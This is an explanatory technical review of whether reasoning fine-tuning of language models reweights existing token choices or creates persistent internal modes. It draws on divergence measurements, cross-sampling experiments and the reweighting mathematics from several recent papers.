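# Does reasoning fine-tuning give a language model new internal modes, or only change which tokens it prefers?

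## What is the dispute, and what would each side predict?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but solves hard mathematics unreliably. Further training can turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps, called a trace, before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

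Researchers disagree about what reasoning fine-tuning changes inside a language model. On one account, the base model could already write the successful solutions, and training makes it pick them more often by shifting its choice of token at a few places. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba argues for something close to this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), after finding that training barely changes most next-token distributions. On the other account, training reorganises the network's hidden activity into lasting modes, and the model switches between them as it works through a problem. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues report modes of this kind in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026). Stated precisely, the two accounts overlap a good deal, and some of the evidence that people cite for one is also what the other would predict.

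### How a transformer carries anything forward

The models are transformers, which turn each token into a long vector of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into the next-token distribution.

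The model processes each new token starting from its first layer, so information can carry over from earlier tokens only through the written text or through attention. Each sampled token becomes part of the text, which is input for everything after it. Attention lets a layer look up information that the network stored at earlier positions. This lookup has a limit that matters for talk of "modes". A layer can read only what earlier positions held at its own depth, so later positions can use a result from layer 30 only from layer 31 upwards. That result can reach their lower layers only through the text.

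Sampling the next token is the only random step when a language model generates text. With fixed weights, the text so far determines every activation. A lasting mode must therefore be a way the weights respond to the text, because the network keeps no separate memory. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes "Wait, let me check that" and then spends six sentences checking. Its activations over those sentences will probably resemble one another, but they might do so just as much in a base model reading the same words. To check, researchers use teacher forcing, which means running a model over text it did not write and recording its probabilities and activations. When both models read identical text, any difference between them comes from the weights.

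### Two kinds of training, and which models had which

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own traces and rewards it when the answer passes an automatic check. In mathematics the check compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests. Guo and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in their case. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the rewards are 1 and 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive scores and lowers it for the rest. The score applies to the whole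 answer, so it doesn't identify which steps were good. But if a choice appears as often in right answers as in wrong ones, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A question contributes nothing if all 16 answers succeed or all 16 fail.

Distillation trains a model on traces written by a stronger model, raising the probability of each token the stronger model chose. Guo and colleagues collected about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning samples. They drew the reasoning traces from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 and kept only those that were correct and readable. They then fine-tuned six smaller models on the full collection for two to three passes. Because this training targets every token, even where the choice of word doesn't affect the answer, a distilled model learns the stronger model's phrasing as well as its mathematics.

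Five families of models recur in the evidence. Three were trained by reinforcement learning without an imitation stage after pretraining. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) each trained a 32-billion-parameter model by RLVR, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one simple recipe to ten base models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fourth family, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, was trained by imitation alone, while the fifth, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning.

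| Models | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | RLVR |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Distillation |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised training on reasoning demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |

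The two sides have mostly studied models trained by different methods. The main token-level results in *Sparse but Critical* concern DAPO and a SimpleRL model. Harrasse and colleagues compare three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with their base models, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. None of these four pairs isolates the effect of RLVR. It is quite possible that both sides are right about the models they studied, in which case part of the dispute is about training methods rather than reasoning.

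A "base model" may also show reasoning behavior before any reasoning training. Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5, which was pretrained on a great deal of synthetic data, already produces self-reflection, and RLVR had little effect on this behavior in the 7B and 32B versions. In Mistral-Small-24B, however, RLVR raised the share of responses with checking and backtracking from nearly 0% to about 50%. The claim that training only brings out existing behavior will therefore look stronger on Qwen than on Mistral.

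### Reweighting, stated exactly

Suppose that training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of their trained probability divided by their base probability. This problem has a known solution. Writing P₀ for the base model and P* for the ideal trained model:

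> P*(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and P*. The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is zero when the trained model equals P* and lowers the objective otherwise, so P* is the optimum. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this argument and interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the likelihood, and P* as the posterior over answers, given success.

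A model writes tokens, though, so the formula has to come down to that level. Let V(text) be the average of exp(reward/β) when the base model finishes the answer from that text. Add up P* over all the answers that begin with the text, and the sum is P₀(text) × V(text) / Z. Do the same for the text with one more token, divide the second sum by the first, and Z cancels:

> P*(token, given text) = P₀(token, given text) × V(text with token) / V(text)

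The ideal trained model multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the prospects after the token to the prospects before it. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives the same rule in different notation, with the average over the base model's tokens in the denominator.

Suppose a base model gives token A a probability of 0.90 and token B 0.10. It reaches the right answer 20% of the time when it continues from A and 80% of the time when it continues from B. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and exp(1/β) is 20, so β is about 0.33.

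- V after A is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8.
- V after B is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2.
- V before the choice is 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 16.2 = 5.94.
- B rises to 0.10 × 16.2 / 5.94, about 0.27, and A falls to about 0.73.

If A and B led to success equally often, both ratios would be 1 and neither probability would move.

The ideal model still chooses A more often than B, even though B was four times as likely to succeed before training, because training also reweights every later choice. The model now succeeds 83% of the time from A and 99% from B, which raises its overall accuracy from 26% to 88%. If training had changed this token and nothing after it, accuracy would have reached only 36%. Shrinking the penalty toward zero makes little difference, since B's probability then approaches 0.31, the share of the base model's successful answers that go through B.

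The rule also limits how far training can shift probabilities. With exp(1/β) at 20, no reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two tokens by more than a factor of 20, so a token to which the base model gives probability 0.99 cannot fall below about 0.83. The account needs constraints like this because a transformer gives every token a probability above zero, so one can always write the trained probability as the base probability times a ratio, whatever training did. "Reweighting" is a substantive claim only if that ratio tracks the success the base model would have had from that point.

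Ideal reweighting predicts that fine-tuning will change few token distributions wherever few choices affect success. Most tokens in a solution finish a word, copy a number or pick between equivalent phrasings, so their probabilities should barely change. Finding that few distributions change would therefore fit this account, but would not by itself rule out new modes that show in the output only occasionally.

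Even pure reweighting requires the network to represent which choices lead to success. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) avoids this requirement by keeping the language model frozen and guiding its choice of tokens with a separate value function, V, defined by letting the frozen model complete the partial text. A model trained with RLVR has no separate value function, so its own weights must compute whatever replaces V. Its activations must therefore differ from the base model's, at least where the choice matters, unless the base model was already computing V without using it. An activation that encoded V would also tend to persist from sentence to sentence, because V's average over the base model's next tokens equals its present value. A persistent internal signal in a reasoning model is therefore compatible with pure reweighting.

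### Where real training departs from the ideal

Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty from DAPO, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning long traces can diverge far from its starting point anyway. Open-Reasoner-Zero also omits it. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes the optimum, because a model can maximise reward by always writing the same right answer, however unlikely that answer was at the start. DAPO's training procedure still limits how far the model moves. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its old value within one round of updates, and training stops after a finite number of rounds.

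SimpleRL-Zoo keeps a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001 for models up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also used 0.001, but its trainers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the final model close to the original base. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so these coefficients are not exactly the β in the formula. The formula is best treated as a rough guide to how little a model could change and still benefit from the reward. It does not apply to distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's distribution rather than to build on the base model's successes.

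One well-known objection to reweighting rests on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It holds that if training only reshuffled answers the base model already gives, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B after RLVR stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base on two competition benchmarks, with k as high as 128, and they conclude that training did more than rerank the top k candidates. That conclusion follows, but the lead is also compatible with exact reweighting, which is much broader than reranking the top k because it can make rare answers much more likely. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it has a 12% chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts. Exact reweighting by a factor of 20 raises the success rate to about 2% per attempt,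 and the chance over 128 attempts to 92%.

Harrasse and colleagues cite several studies with the reverse finding, in which base models match or overtake their RL-trained versions at large k. This may be harder to explain, because ideal reweighting never lowers the chance of success on a problem whose reward is known. An overtaken model has therefore lost right answers that it used to reach. The cause could be the lack of a strong penalty, or the model's learned estimate of what leads to success could be failing on new problems.

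### Reorganisation into modes, stated exactly

The rival account also needs a precise definition, since "mode" can mean many things. Harrasse and colleagues treat each sentence of a reasoning trace as one step and assume that the model is in one of a few hidden regimes at each step. If these regimes amount to a reorganisation of reasoning, three things should hold.

1. Regimes persist. The next step is in the same regime as the present one more often than chance would have it. At a persistence of 0.8, for instance, a regime lasts five sentences on average.
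2. Regimes govern later activations. Which regime the model is in makes a difference to how its activations move at the steps that follow.
3. Regimes can be switched. If an experimenter puts the network into another regime, the reasoning that follows changes to suit.

The first two conditions are Harrasse and colleagues' own. Their third is that one can identify the regimes from activations, which is a requirement on the measurement. Switching is a stronger condition, and the account seems to need it, because only an intervention can show that the regime helps cause the model's output. In a typical solution, the model restates the problem, calculates, checks and answers. A statistical procedure that sorts sentences into groups could recover these phases from almost any competent solution, and they would persist and help to predict what comes next simply because the text has phases.

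Harrasse and colleagues offer a possible mechanism by which RLVR could produce such regimes. A reward for the whole trace may favour strategies that stay coherent over many steps. When staying in the current regime would lead to more reward than switching to any other, training pushes the model to stay. Pretraining applies no such pressure because it scores one token at a time. They add that on this view RLVR strengthens structure that the base model already has, which brings them closer to the other side than their title suggests. The argument also fits their models poorly, since the three distilled ones learned by predicting the next token of a teacher's traces and never received a reward. Those models might have copied persistence from a teacher that acquired it through reward, but that is a further hypothesis.

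Venhoff and colleagues distinguish a reasoning mechanism, such as checking a result or backtracking, from the heuristic for when to use it. A model could learn when to use mechanisms it already has. This would fit either account, because the change could be a few reweighted tokens or a regime that lasts for a paragraph.

The two accounts differ less than their slogans suggest. Even if fine-tuning only changes which tokens the model prefers, one changed token can redirect the text that follows and make the model appear to have a new mode. A real new mode could also affect only a few tokens. The predictions therefore differ most when an experimenter holds the text fixed.

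| What one measures | If training reweights choices | If training reorganises activity into modes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token distributions | Changes gather where the choice affects success, and their size follows the difference in success | Changes follow the regime, in runs of several sentences or at the points where it switches; they may still be few |
| Activations on identical text | Differences mostly carry information about which choices succeed; regimes look much the same in both models | The trained model's regimes last longer or follow different rules, even where both models predict the same next token |
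| Interventions | Swapping tokens at decision points moves accuracy most of the way; changing the regime with the text held fixed adds little | Changing the regime alters the kind of reasoning for several steps, even with the text up to that point held fixed |

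## At how many positions does reinforcement learning change the next token?

RLVR leaves the next-token distribution almost unchanged at most positions in a solution. The fullest measurements are in the Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical*, which compared base and trained models on identical text. On the AIME 2024 problems, the distributions of Qwen2.5-32B and its trained version were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions after DAPO training and at more than 98% after SimpleRL training. Distilling a stronger model's reasoning into Qwen2.5-32B changed the distribution at far more positions.

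### How the comparison works

The team first had the trained model write 32 answers to each problem. It then ran both models over those answers and compared their next-token distributions at every position. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which takes the average M of two distributions P and Q and finds how far each lies from it:

> JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the average of ln(P/M) over tokens drawn from P. The JS divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no token has nonzero probability under both.

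In the earlier two-token example, ideal reweighting lowered the probability of token A from 0.90 to 0.73 and raised that of token B from 0.10 to 0.27. Averaging the distributions before and after reweighting gives 0.815 for A and 0.185 for B.

- KL(base, M) = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.815) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.185), about 0.028.
- KL(trained, M) = 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.815) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.185), about 0.022.
- The JS divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.025.

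Most of the team's finer analyses count a position as divergent only if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1. The shift in the example is well below that, even though it nearly triples the chance of the better token. B's probability would have to rise to about 0.50 to pass the threshold. If A and B swapped probabilities, the divergence would be 0.37.

The headline percentages also depend on how the team sampled text. It used top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.7 and discards the rest, and it made the same cut before measuring divergence. In the example, A's probability alone reaches 0.7 in both models, so each truncated distribution puts all its probability on A and the divergence is zero. If A's probability in the trained model fell slightly further, to 0.69, B would enter that model's set and the divergence would jump to 0.12.

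The truncated figures describe what the models would write at this setting, which helps explain benchmark scores, but they capture small changes in preference poorly. When the team repeated the measurement on AIME 2025 with estimates of the full distributions, the values at the great majority of positions were still near zero, so truncation does not create the sparsity.

### The share of positions that change

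"Sparse" changes can still affect many positions because reasoning traces are long. In an answer of 3,000 tokens, 17% is about 500 positions and 2% is 60. Some of these changed only a little, falling between "near zero" and the threshold of 0.1.

The team attributes the gap between the two models to DAPO's looser constraints, since it has no KL penalty and a higher clipping ceiling. But DAPO and SimpleRL also differ in other ways, including how much accuracy they gained. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on the same data, once with DAPO's usual ceiling of 1.28 times the old probability and once with 1.20. Training with the lower ceiling changed fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

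The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B, which the team trained for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model, and for DAPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mistral-Small-24B may be the most informative case. Zeng and colleagues saw checking and backtracking emerge in this model, where they had been almost absent, yet its next-token distributions also changed at few positions. A behavior can therefore be nearly new to a model's output even when most of the model's token choices stay the same, which weakens any argument that infers unchanged reasoning directly from sparse changes.

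To see how the changes develop, the team measured earlier checkpoints on answers from the final 7B model (step 200). Divergence from the base model grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The overlap between each checkpoint's set of divergent positions and the final set rose slowly at first, then quickly near the end. That late rise is hard to interpret, because the overlap has to reach 100% at step 200 whatever happened earlier.

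### Where the changes fall

Divergence is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. *Sparse but Critical* connects the early peak with the choice of an overall approach, and the late rise with formatting the answer and ending the response.

Divergence may also peak early because the base model's context at the start contains only the question. A thousand tokens later, the context includes a long passage in the trained model's style, and base models are good at continuing a passage in the same style. Some of the fall in divergence may therefore come from the base model imitating the trained model's style. If the text shifts the base model into the trained model's mode, the measurement will show almost no difference between them.

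These averages also hide a lot of variation within individual responses, where high divergence occurs sporadically from beginning to end. An average by position cannot show whether the divergent tokens cluster as the modes account predicts.

The percentages might not hold for other text, because the trained model wrote all the text used here. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used answers from both the base model and the trained model in three pairs: DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and a model trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. The histograms of KL divergence were almost identical for the two sources of text, with a sharp peak near zero. This is good evidence that the sparsity is not limited to text from the trained model, but it comes from the same Qwen Pilot Team, so it is not an independent replication.

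SimpleRL was not among those pairs, and the choice of text may matter more for it. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the SimpleRL model supplied the token wherever divergence exceeded 0.03. This happened at 7.6% of positions in the average response, whereas only about 2% of positions differ noticeably on SimpleRL's own text. Part of the gap could come from averaging by response, which gives short answers more weight.

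The word at a position is a weak guide to whether the next-token distribution there changed. Under DAPO, the frequent tokens at divergent positions include common function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations, while numerals and operators dominate where divergence is low. Yet most occurrences of "the" show hardly any divergence, and it is still among the most frequent divergent tokens because very common words turn up often in almost any sample. Whether the distribution changes seems to depend on the choice the model faces at that point in the argument.

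### Uncertain and confident predictions

In earlier work, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to look for the important positions. Entropy is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens a model might write. It is zero when the model is certain, about 0.33 for a choice between two tokens at 0.90 and 0.10, and about 0.69 for an even choice between two. In over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, half the positions had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait" were typical of the uncertain positions, which Wang and colleagues call forks. The most certain positions mostly completed a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

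They then trained models with DAPO, using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in the update. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Training on all tokens | Training on the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The evidence from models outside the Qwen family is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems under DAPO until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on a stronger model's answers. Training on the uncertain 20% still did better after that, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find the result less convincing.

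This experiment shows which tokens supply a useful training signal. It doesn't show where the model's predictions change, because all positions share the same weights and an update computed from one fifth of the tokens can alter predictions at the rest.

The Qwen Pilot Team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot, and separately with extra weight on tokens whose probabilities had changed little. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% in the first case and to 44.9% in the second. When opposite emphases help about equally, the gain is weak evidence about which tokens matter. The result from Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence because the opposite emphasis did badly in their experiment.

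They also found that the model mostly stays uncertain at the same positions after training. After DAPO training of Qwen3-14B, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance. But entropy doesn't show which token the model prefers. If training changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.90, the model's preference reverses while the entropy stays the same.

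*Sparse but Critical* compares the next-token distributions directly and partly disagrees with the earlier account. It finds that the positions that barely change are mostly ones where the base model was confident. But under DAPO the divergent positions range from high to low entropy, so training also overturned some confident predictions. SimpleRL's changes fall more heavily on uncertain positions. Of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one trained with a higher clipping ceiling had a larger share of divergent positions where the base model had been confident. This suggests that looser clipping at least partly explains why DAPO overturns confident predictions. DAPO also lacks a KL penalty, which would discourage such changes.

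The two studies are compatible on most points. Most of what changes under RLVR is probably at uncertain positions, but a method that examines only those positions will miss some large changes. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the missed changes matter. They replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's, and recovered the gain in accuracy with fewer replacements when they chose positions by divergence than when they chose them by entropy.

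### Mostly old candidates in a new order

Where the trained model diverges widely from the base model, training has much more often promoted a token that the base model already ranked highly than introduced one that the base model rated very unlikely. At divergent positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL.

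At around 30% of the positions behind those figures, the trained model kept the base model's first choice but became much more or less sure of it. Without these positions, roughly 70% of DAPO's new first choices had been the base model's second or third choice, as had more than 80% of SimpleRL's. This still suggests that training mostly promotes tokens the base model already ranked highly rather than introducing new ones, though less strongly than the full figures do.

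Under DAPO, about 5% of the first choices at divergent positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. Since fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions differ noticeably, these choices occur at less than 1% of all positions, or at most about 25 in an answer of 3,000 tokens. They could still matter, because at a top-p of 0.7 a token with probability 0.01 is usually cut before sampling, so the base model would almost never have written these continuations. In the 7B model, the higher clipping ceiling made such choices more common. This makes sense because clipping limits relative growth, which restricts rare tokens most. In one round, a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.0028 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further.

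In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team notes that the rare promotions may contribute to better reasoning and that its stronger models show more of them. The team's plain-language summary of the paper also says that the amount of novelty varies between methods.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but cut off the least likely tokens while the model was generating its training answers. Even a mild cut, at a top-p of 0.95, lowered performance substantially, which suggests that low-probability tokens are useful during training. Because the cut removes all of these tokens at once, the experiment can't show that the drop came from losing the few that training would have made much more likely.

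### Why distillation changes more

JS divergence has no sign, so it cannot show whether training made a particular token more or less likely. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the base model's log probability for each token in the text from the trained model's. These differences have a long positive tail on text from the trained model and a long negative tail on text from the base model.

Any two different models would show some separation of this kind, because it follows from the definition. The average difference over tokens drawn from the trained model's full distribution is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, and the average over the base model's tokens is minus a KL divergence. More interestingly, the tokens with the largest increases had low probabilities before training and still had fairly low ones afterwards.

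They attribute both this and the sparsity to how the training update works. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. To raise the log-probability of a token with probability p, the update raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, which add up to 1 − p. Adding the sizes of these changes gives a total proportional to 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.8 for one with probability 0.10.

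A model writes unlikely tokens less often, so the average push weights each token's push by its probability. With two tokens at probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.04. With both at 0.50, it is 1, about 25 times as large. Confident predictions therefore get little push on average, which fits the finding that most of them don't change. This argument is incomplete because all positions share the same weights, so a push at one position also changes the scores at others.

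The same arithmetic applies to distillation, which also raises the log-probability of tokens, but those tokens come from a teacher model. Under RLVR the model trains on its own text, so it already gives most of the tokens a high probability. In distillation, wherever the model gives the teacher's token a low probability, the update is large and always raises that token's probability. Distillation should therefore change the next token at many more positions than RLVR does.

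*Sparse but Critical* includes a control, a copy of Qwen2.5-32B (DAPO's base model) fine-tuned for five passes over 42,000 examples from a collection distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This distilled model differed from the base at many more positions than DAPO did, and by larger amounts. Divergence was again highest near the start but stayed raised through the whole response. At divergent positions, the distilled model shared fewer of its top candidates with the base model, and more of its first choices had been very unlikely under the base model. Its predictions were also much more certain than the base model's. So fine-tuning does not always change only a small number of positions.

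The two models in this comparison learned from different data as well as by different methods. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning from the correct answers alone and by imitation of Qwen3-32B solutions that had reached the correct answer. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement learning and to 52.0% with imitation of the teacher's long-form reasoning. Yet the imitating models moved much further from the base in KL divergence, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. Their tokens also changed rank more, and at many more positions. On mathematics, the words that shifted most in the reinforcement-learning model were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while those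 in the model that imitated long-form reasoning were of many kinds.

The models' similar accuracy rules out the explanation that the imitating model changed more because it improved more. However, the result does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on a model's own text. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers would help separate them, because that model would learn by imitation but without a teacher's text.

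The 83% and 98% measured under RLVR may not hold for the distilled models that Harrasse and colleagues studied. Those models probably differ from their bases at a large share of positions, so any comparison of their activations has to allow for that.

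## Do those few tokens account for the gain in accuracy?

For Qwen2.5-32B, swapping a small share of tokens between the base model and its RLVR-trained version is enough to move almost the whole gain in accuracy from one to the other. *Sparse but Critical* shows this with a method called cross-sampling. The result shows how much the base model can do when the trained model picks certain tokens for it, but not how the trained model picks them or whether the base model would ever have picked them on its own.

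### How cross-sampling works

One model, the primary, writes the answer, and the other intervenes at selected positions.

1. Both models read the question and all the text so far, and each computes a next-token distribution.
2. If the JS divergence between the two distributions exceeds a fixed threshold, the next token comes from the intervening model. Otherwise it comes from the primary model.
3. The token joins the text, which both models read at the next step.
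4. Once the interventions reach a set number, called the budget, the primary model finishes the answer alone.

In the forward direction, the base model is the primary model and the trained model supplies some of its tokens. The reverse direction swaps these roles. The models exchange only text, not activations. Both may sample the same token even where their distributions differ, so the Qwen Pilot Team counts only the interventions that changed the token.

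The table shows how many tokens per answer, on average, had to be changed to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The team sampled 32 answers to each problem, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Problems | Trained model | Direction | Changed tokens | Share of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% to over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
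| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% to over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% to over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% to under 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 borrowed tokens scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model. The team suggests the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but a lead of one or two points on 30 problems could also be due to chance.

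The base model's accuracy rose steadily as more of its tokens were replaced with the trained model's, and even the first few replacements helped. When the trained model's tokens were replaced with the base model's, its accuracy fell just as steadily. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, and some meant the same as the ones they replaced, yet they still led the trained model to wrong answers.

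### What a recovered score shows

Part of this result follows from the design. If the base model uses the trained model's token wherever their distributions differ by more than a small threshold, the two models have nearly the same distribution at the remaining positions. The mixture is then close to the trained model and should score about as well. When the trained model uses the base model's tokens instead, the mixture is close to the base model and should score about as well as that model does. Hundreds of differences too small to trigger a swap could still have added up to a change in accuracy over a long answer, but they evidently didn't.

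The runs with a small budget are more informative because the primary model finishes alone while large differences between the two models still lie ahead. Even so, a few early tokens from the trained model raised accuracy. The base model can therefore continue well from a text in which another model made some of the choices, using its own weights for the algebra and arithmetic that follow. This ability, together with the fact that the base model wrote over 90% of the tokens in every forward run, counts against a strong version of the mode account, in which new internal activity has to shape most of the words.

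But cross-sampling does not show that the trained model's internal activity resembles the base model's. At every step, the trained model reads the whole text, including the parts the base model wrote, and computes its own activations. Its predictions help determine where an intervention happens, and it supplies the token. If a lasting regime steers those predictions, that regime is active throughout the experiment and affects the text through the borrowed tokens. A large gain in accuracy would show that the base model can make use of those tokens, but not how the trained model arrived at them.

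The reverse runs look like a better test of whether a mode persists, since a trained model in a robust mode might recover from a few foreign tokens. The trained model mostly did not recover, but the foreign tokens may themselves have moved it out of its mode. Fitting regimes to cross-sampled text would help show whether they did.

The steady rise with the budget is also hard to interpret. An average over 30 problems would look smooth even if every problem had its own abrupt turning point, so the rise doesn't rule out a mode that switches on all at once.

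### The opening word and the later choices

In a second study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO, without any imitation stage. At each position, they compared only the two models' most likely tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they let the base model sample as usual. Using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

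They also gave the base model less help and measured what was left of the gain.

| Help given to the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| First word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
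| (The trained model alone) | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and every answer from the mixture began with that word. This one word, which can be added without a trained model, accounts for perhaps a third of the gain. The estimate is shaky, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. In the third row, the trained model only marks the places where the base model should use its most probable token instead of sampling. Using the trained model's tokens at those places adds another 3.7 points, or 40% of the gain. These shares are not independent, because a later choice may help only after a certain opening.

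The number of swapped tokens probably overstates the number of decisions that matter. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers from the mixture, on problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The answers contained 9,099 visible replacements, about 240 each. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, while openings, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%. Nobody has found the smallest set of replacements that would keep the gain.

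Making the base model write the trained model's conspicuous words does not reproduce the gain in accuracy. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" at points where the trained model often writes it, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes the word nearly six times per answer. The base model's confidence predicts fairly well where training changed the distribution most, but choosing the right token at those points is much harder. These results are what we would expect if the trained weights compute something like V, the prospect of success from each possible continuation. That computation has to depend on the problem, so a list of useful words cannot replace it.

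### Could the base model have found these solutions alone?

*Sparse but Critical* says RLVR steers the model onto paths the base model could already reach. Cross-sampling cannot establish this, because the base model did not choose the borrowed tokens. If the base model had a 0.3 probability of choosing each of 38 such tokens, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem may be higher, since many other paths may lead to the same answer. To estimate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, researchers sample many answers and compute pass@k.

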